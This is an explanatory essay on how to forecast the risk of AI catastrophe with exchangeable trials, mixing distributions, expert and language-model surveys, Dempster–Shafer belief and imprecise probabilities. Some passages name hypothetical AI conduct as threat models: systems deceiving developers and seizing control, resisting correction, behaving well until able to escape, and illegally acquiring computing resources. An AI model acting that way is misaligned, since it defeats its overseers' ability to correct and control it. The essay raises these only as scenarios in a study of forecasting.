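The table gives the probability that no trial fails under four mixing distributions. All four have a mean of 20% and give a correlation of 0.5625 between any two trials, so they assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of any single trial or pair of trials. The beta distribution has α = 0.156 and β = 0.622.

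| Number of trials | Easy and hard worlds | Beta distribution | Rate of 0 (credence 0.69) or 65% (0.31) | Rate of 8.75% (credence 0.88) or 100% (0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.0001 |

The fourth column gives the highest probability possible for any mixing distribution with this mean and correlation, and the fifth gives the lowest. Depending on the distribution, the probability that nobody fails ranges from 0.55 to 0.69 for five developers, and from 0.0001 to 0.69 for a hundred trials.

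The chance of a long safe record, like the chance of surviving for many years, depends mostly on the credence a person gives to rates close to zero. The beta distribution has 43% of its weight on rates below 1%, and 30% on rates below 0.1%. Few people could say confidently how they would divide their credence between rates that small, and the first few trials won't help them, because success is almost certain at any such rate.

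Someone who is unsure which mixing distribution to use still needs one. Giving equal credence to the running example and the beta distribution means using a third mixing distribution, the average of the two, under which a hundred safe trials have a probability of 0.20.

### What one world can teach

Outcomes are evidence about which world we are in. In the hard world, an observer will soon be sure that the rate is not 5%. But this doesn't show whether 0.2 was the right credence to start with, because someone who started at 0.02 would reach the same conclusion a trial or two later.

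The same problem arises in statistics when researchers estimate a mixing distribution from data. Nguyen and Wei explain that this takes several copies of the exchangeable sequence. With m copies of N trials each, increasing N reduces the error in the estimated rates roughly in proportion to 1/√N, but the estimated weights on those rates improve only as m grows. To estimate the 0.2 in the running example to within about 4 percentage points, a researcher would need a hundred worlds, each with enough trials to tell whether it was easy or hard.

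Very short sequences aren't enough to identify the mixing distribution either, however many there are. If the distribution has at most k possible rates, 2k − 1 trials per sequence are enough, so three are enough for two rates. With two trials per world, nobody could distinguish the running example from the fourth column of the table, because both give probabilities of 0.20 for one failure and 0.13 for two.

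A forecaster could use nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous technologies as substitutes for the missing worlds, treating them as exchangeable with AI, each with its own long-run failure rate. She then has many sequences and can estimate how the rates vary. Applying that estimate to AI depends on the judgement that AI is exchangeable with the others. Anyone who thinks AI might resist correction believes it has a relevant feature that the other technologies lack, and has to decide how much to infer about AI from their record.

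She could also check how accurate her forecasts are in general. If she gives a credence of 0.2 to many unrelated claims, about a fifth of them should turn out to be true. A good record on such claims is a reason to trust her judgement in general, but a weaker reason to trust it on a question unlike any she has answered before.

### Reading a distribution off a survey

Since data can't supply the mixing distribution, people often turn to experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares the answers 1,321 AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with those of language models. The survey asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.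 The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

If a researcher is unsure about θ, their answer gives only the mean of their own distribution for θ, so this spread is not a mixing distribution. Treating each answer as a possible value of θ would give a correlation between two trials of 0.23² / (0.162 × 0.838), or about 0.39.

Disagreement between people can therefore exist without uncertainty about θ, and vice versa. Suppose everyone in one group holds the credences of the running example. They all answer 20%, so the survey shows no disagreement, yet each of them thinks that two developers' failures have a correlation of 0.5625. In a second group, 80% of the people are certain that the rate is 5% and the other 20% are certain that it is 80%. Their answers have the same distribution as the credences in the running example, but each of them believes that developers fail independently.

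An outsider can turn the second group's answers into a mixing distribution by assuming that one member is right and that each is equally likely to be that member. The outsider's variance for θ is then the variance of the answers plus the average of the members' own variances. It is therefore at least as large as the variance of the answers, and the outsider's correlation would be at least 0.39.

The assumption fails if part of the spread is noise. A researcher who says 5% today might say 10% next week. Kauk could measure this noise for the language models because he asked each one five times. Only about 54% of the variance in single answers came from differences between models and their settings, and the rest was variation between the same model's repeated answers. A survey that asks each person once cannot separate this noise from differences between people.

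Agreement can be just as misleading. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Using these answers as a mixing distribution would imply a correlation of only 0.02. Kauk doesn't regard them as independent judgements. In 18% of the explanations the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and he thinks their answers plausibly average what people have already written. Models released from March 2026 onwards gave more similar answers than earlier models, but this could be only because newer models share more training data.

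### When people disagree about causes

Some people object that the dispute over AI catastrophe doesn't fit this approach, because the running example assumes that everyone agrees on how the world works apart from one unknown number. One critic compares this with an asteroid heading for Earth. No such asteroid has struck in human history, but astronomers agree on the laws of its motion, and each new observation narrows the range of possible paths. People with very different starting opinions will soon agree on the probability of an impact.

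The critic argues that with AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. Some may think that capable systems learn to deceive their developers and later seize control, while others may think that companies, markets and governments will correct problems as they appear. If both accounts predict the same events up to now, the evidence so far can't shift anyone's credences between the two.

Suppose the first account implies a failure rate of 80% and the second a rate of 5%. A pessimist with credence 0.9 in the first account puts the risk at 72.5%, and an optimist with credence 0.2 puts it at 20%. If each quiet month were 1% more probable under the second account, it would take 360 quiet months, or 30 years, to bring the pessimist's estimate down to 20%.

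The usual reply is that a mixture can range over models as well as parameters. Each account implies its own distribution for θ, and a person can average these distributions, weighting each by their credence in the account. Hewitt and Savage's version of the theorem already allows the shared unknown to be a whole probability distribution, so the mathematics doesn't require everyone to agree on a mechanism. This answers the charge that a probability of AI catastrophe is meaningless, but not the critic's other complaint, that two reasonable people may have different weights and no evidence that would bring them to agree.

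One of the critic's readers thought such evidence was common, because people argue about AI risk by pointing to facts about algorithms, economics and politics, and an ideal reasoner could learn a great deal from those facts. The critic answered that the amount of data does not matter if the accounts fit it equally well, and that some events push the two sides in opposite directions. For instance, an AI system that finds many security flaws could alarm one side and reassure the other, which sees a tool for fixing them.

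The critic proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on what they would conclude from it. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist agree that this has a 50% chance of happening within five years if the first account is right, and a 2% chance if the second is.

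| | Optimist's forecast | Pessimist's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 72.5% |
| If the event happens | 70% | 80% |
| If five years pass without it | 13% | 67% |

If the event happens, the gap between the two forecasts shrinks from 52 points to 10, but if it doesn't, both forecasts fall and the gap stays about as wide as before. Tests that both sides agree on can therefore settle the dispute much faster when the event happens than when it doesn't.

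The two sides may also be estimating the probability of different events. Nobody can verify at any given date whether a disempowerment of humanity is permanent, since people might still recover later. De Finetti gave probabilities only to events that someone could check, so he would have asked for a definition with an observable threshold, such as a number of deaths by a given year.

### Models nobody has thought of

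A mixture over models covers only the models someone has put into it. This matters less for exchangeable yes-or-no trials, because every model under which the trials are exchangeable amounts to a distribution over rates between 0 and 1. A person who spreads some credence over the whole interval has therefore left room for all such models, including those nobody has imagined.

The trouble comes from models in which the trials are not exchangeable. Suppose a person doubts that the easy and hard worlds cover every possibility and puts credence 0.1 on "something else", which reduces the other two credences to 0.72 and 0.18. In the third column of the table, "something else" is a constant failure rate that can take any value. In the last column, its risk may also change over time, for example because AI systems behave well until they are able to escape. The ranges show how much the forecast for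 the next trial depends on what "something else" turns out to be.

| Safe trials so far | Easy and hard worlds only | "Something else" has a constant rate | "Something else" may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 18% to 28% | 18% to 28% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 4.5% to 6.5% | 4.5% to 18% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 0.2% to 5.0% | 0.2% to 96% |

After a hundred safe trials, the range in the last column is very wide. Such a record is very unlikely in both the easy and hard worlds, so nearly all the credence could move to "something else". Bayes' rule can't determine how much should move, because the person has never said what probabilities "something else" gives to outcomes.

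Solomonoff's prior includes every pattern that a computer program can generate. It is not computable, so nobody can use it exactly. It also depends on the programming language. Each extra bit needed to write down an account halves its prior weight. If one account of AI risk takes 20 more bits in one language than in another, while its rival's length stays the same, the prior odds between the two change by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. A critic can therefore argue that choosing a language is a judgement about which accounts are simple.

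### Belief and plausibility

Some researchers respond by giving up the single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that probability suits randomness better than ignorance, and that ignorance dominates in AI risk. Lohn recommends measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, in which the belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it and its plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

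Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll shows a star is 1/6, because we know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. Someone who wanted a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides we have seen. Lohn writes a state of evidence as three numbers that add up to 1, for the evidence in favour, the evidence against and the ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

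Comparing two people's three numbers can show why they disagree. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.001, and a concerned group put it at 0.25. He converts a triplet to a probability by dividing the evidence in favour by the total evidence for and against. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would have the same belief in extinction and would disagree only about the evidence against it.

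The rolls of the die also share an unknown, since they all depend on the same three hidden sides. The chance of a star, θ, is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, so the probability of exactly one star in two rolls, 2θ(1 − θ), is between 0.28 and 0.50. If we instead combined the triplet for one roll with an identical, independent triplet for the other, the belief in exactly one star would be 0.11 and the plausibility 0.86. Part of this widening comes from giving each roll its own hidden sides, which alone would put the probability between 0.28 and 0.61. The rest comes from the rule for combining triplets, which lets a hidden side count as a star or a blank depending on what the other roll shows. An analyst who uses belief and plausibility therefore still has to model what the trials share.

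Combining the judgments of several experts raises a similar problem. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule for combining triplets. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between the experts and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
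|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The rest is evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, but both experts used the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. The last two rows show how much this assumption matters even with two experts, and it matters more as experts are added. If an analyst took each of Kauk's 241 language models as evidence that supports catastrophe with a belief of 10% and left the other 90% uncommitted, Dempster's rule would give a combined belief in catastrophe of almost exactly 1. If the analyst counted the other 90% as evidence against catastrophe, the rule would give almost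 exactly 0. The models have mostly learned from the same texts, so neither result is meaningful.

Lohn acknowledges that these rules can produce paradoxical results and that none is always preferable. He also accepts that experts may be worse at estimating belief and plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice. He uses them mainly because he thinks they communicate risk better. He advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Someone who prefers de Finetti's approach could get much of the same information by asking for the probability that two developers both fail. An expert who says 25% for one developer failing and 6.25% for both is sure of the rate, while one who says 25% and 20% is far from sure.

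### Sets of exchangeable probabilities

Another alternative still uses probability but allows more than one distribution at a time. De Finetti assumed that a person can name one fair price for any bet. Peter Walley, a statistician, allowed two: the highest price at which the person would buy the bet and the lowest at which they would sell it, with no commitment to trade at prices in between. If the prices meet certain rationality conditions, they correspond to a set of probability distributions. The buying price is the lowest expected value of the bet under any distribution in the set, and the selling price is the highest.

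*Exchangeable lower previsions* (de Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2009) extends exchangeability to this setting. It defines trials as exchangeable for a person if that person is willing to swap any bet on them for the same bet with the trials reordered. This holds exactly when every distribution in the set is exchangeable. For an infinite sequence, de Finetti's theorem then gives a set of mixing distributions instead of one.

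Their definition separates two attitudes that a single probability doesn't distinguish. Suppose an analyst knows that one of two developers fails 10% of the time and the other 30%, but doesn't know which is which and refuses to assign credences. The analyst's set contains two distributions, one for each possibility. A bet that only the first developer fails has a buying price of 0.07, and so does a bet that only the second fails. Although the prices are equal, the analyst wouldn't swap one bet for the other for nothing, because the swap could lose 0.20 on average. The trials are therefore not exchangeable for this analyst, though they would be for someone who gave each possibility a credence of one half. Having no information about the order is enough for exchangeability only if a person is willing to assign equal credences.

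De Cooman and colleagues prove the theorem using polynomials. A bet that pays 1 if the first two trials both fail has an expected value of θ² for anyone who knows the failure rate θ, so it has the same price as a payment of θ². Every bet on finitely many trials corresponds to a polynomial in θ in this way, and a person's prices for these polynomials capture everything they believe about the sequence. These prices also determine the price of any payment that varies continuously with θ, but they may not determine the price of a bet that θ is exactly zero, the hypothesis to which Haldane gave probability one half.

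De Cooman and Quaeghebeur (2009), in *Exchangeability and sets of desirable gambles*, start from the bets a person would accept instead of from prices. Their rules are that the person accepts any bet that might win and can't lose, never accepts one that can't win, and may scale or combine acceptable bets. Exchangeability, as they define it, still holds after the person observes some of the trials and updates.

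A set of mixing distributions can be narrow enough to be useful. Suppose someone accepts failure rates of 5% and 80% but will say only that the credence in the hard world is between 0.1 and 0.4. The probability that one trial fails is then between 12.5% and 35%, and the probability that two both fail is between 6.6% and 26%. After three safe trials, the forecast for the next is between 5.1% and 5.5%, so the evidence has nearly removed the disagreement. But if the set contains every possible mixing distribution, nobody using it can learn anything, because it includes certainty that the rate is 99%, which no run of safe trials would change.

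Walley proposed a compromise for people with almost no prior information, the imprecise Dirichlet model. For yes-or-no trials, the set consists of all beta distributions for which α + β equals a fixed number s. After k failures in n trials, the probability that the next one fails lies between

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

The larger s is, the more slowly the two limits converge. Walley suggested setting s to at most 2, according to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022). With s = 2, the forecast lies between 0 and 17% after ten safe trials, and between 0 and 2% after a hundred.

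The upper limit of 2% already excludes the easy world's rate of 5%, although the set was meant to represent near-ignorance. Engineers face the same problem with common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several backup parts of a machine at once. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that with s = 2 the model learns too fast when there have been no failures of a given kind. One remedy is to let s vary over a range. If s could be as high as 10, the upper limit after a hundred safe trials would be 9%. But someone then has to choose the range, just as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

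### Why a decision needs a single number

Bayesians reply that a person has to act, and that acting amounts to choosing a probability. Suppose a precaution costs 0.20 and prevents a failure that would cost 1. For someone who puts the probability of failure between 12.5% and 35%, the precaution is worth buying at 35% but not at 12.5%. Declining to decide means going without it, which is also what someone with a probability below 20% would do.

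A cautious rule, such as always preparing for the worst distribution in the set, produces decisions but can pass up a certain profit. Suppose the same person is offered a bet for 0.20 that pays 1 if the trial fails. Its worst expected value is 0.125, so the person refuses. The person also refuses a bet for 0.70 that pays 1 if the trial does not fail, because its worst expected value is 0.65. Together the two bets would have cost 0.90 and returned exactly 1. Someone with a single probability would never turn down both, because the bets' expected values would add up to 1, which is more than their total price.

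Defenders of sets can answer that their theory doesn't require this mistake. A person offered both bets together should value the pair at 1 and accept, because de Cooman and colleagues' rules allow a combination to be worth more than the sum of its parts. The person loses only if they judge each offer separately. Defenders can also say that a number chosen just to break a tie carries no information about the risk, and that quoting it as an estimate would mislead others.

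The range of credences shows which decisions depend on the choice of number. If the credence in the hard world is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, a precaution that costs less than 0.125 is worth buying and one that costs more than 0.35 is not. A regulator considering a moratorium that costs 0.20 has to narrow the range, because the moratorium is worth buying only if the credence is above 0.2.
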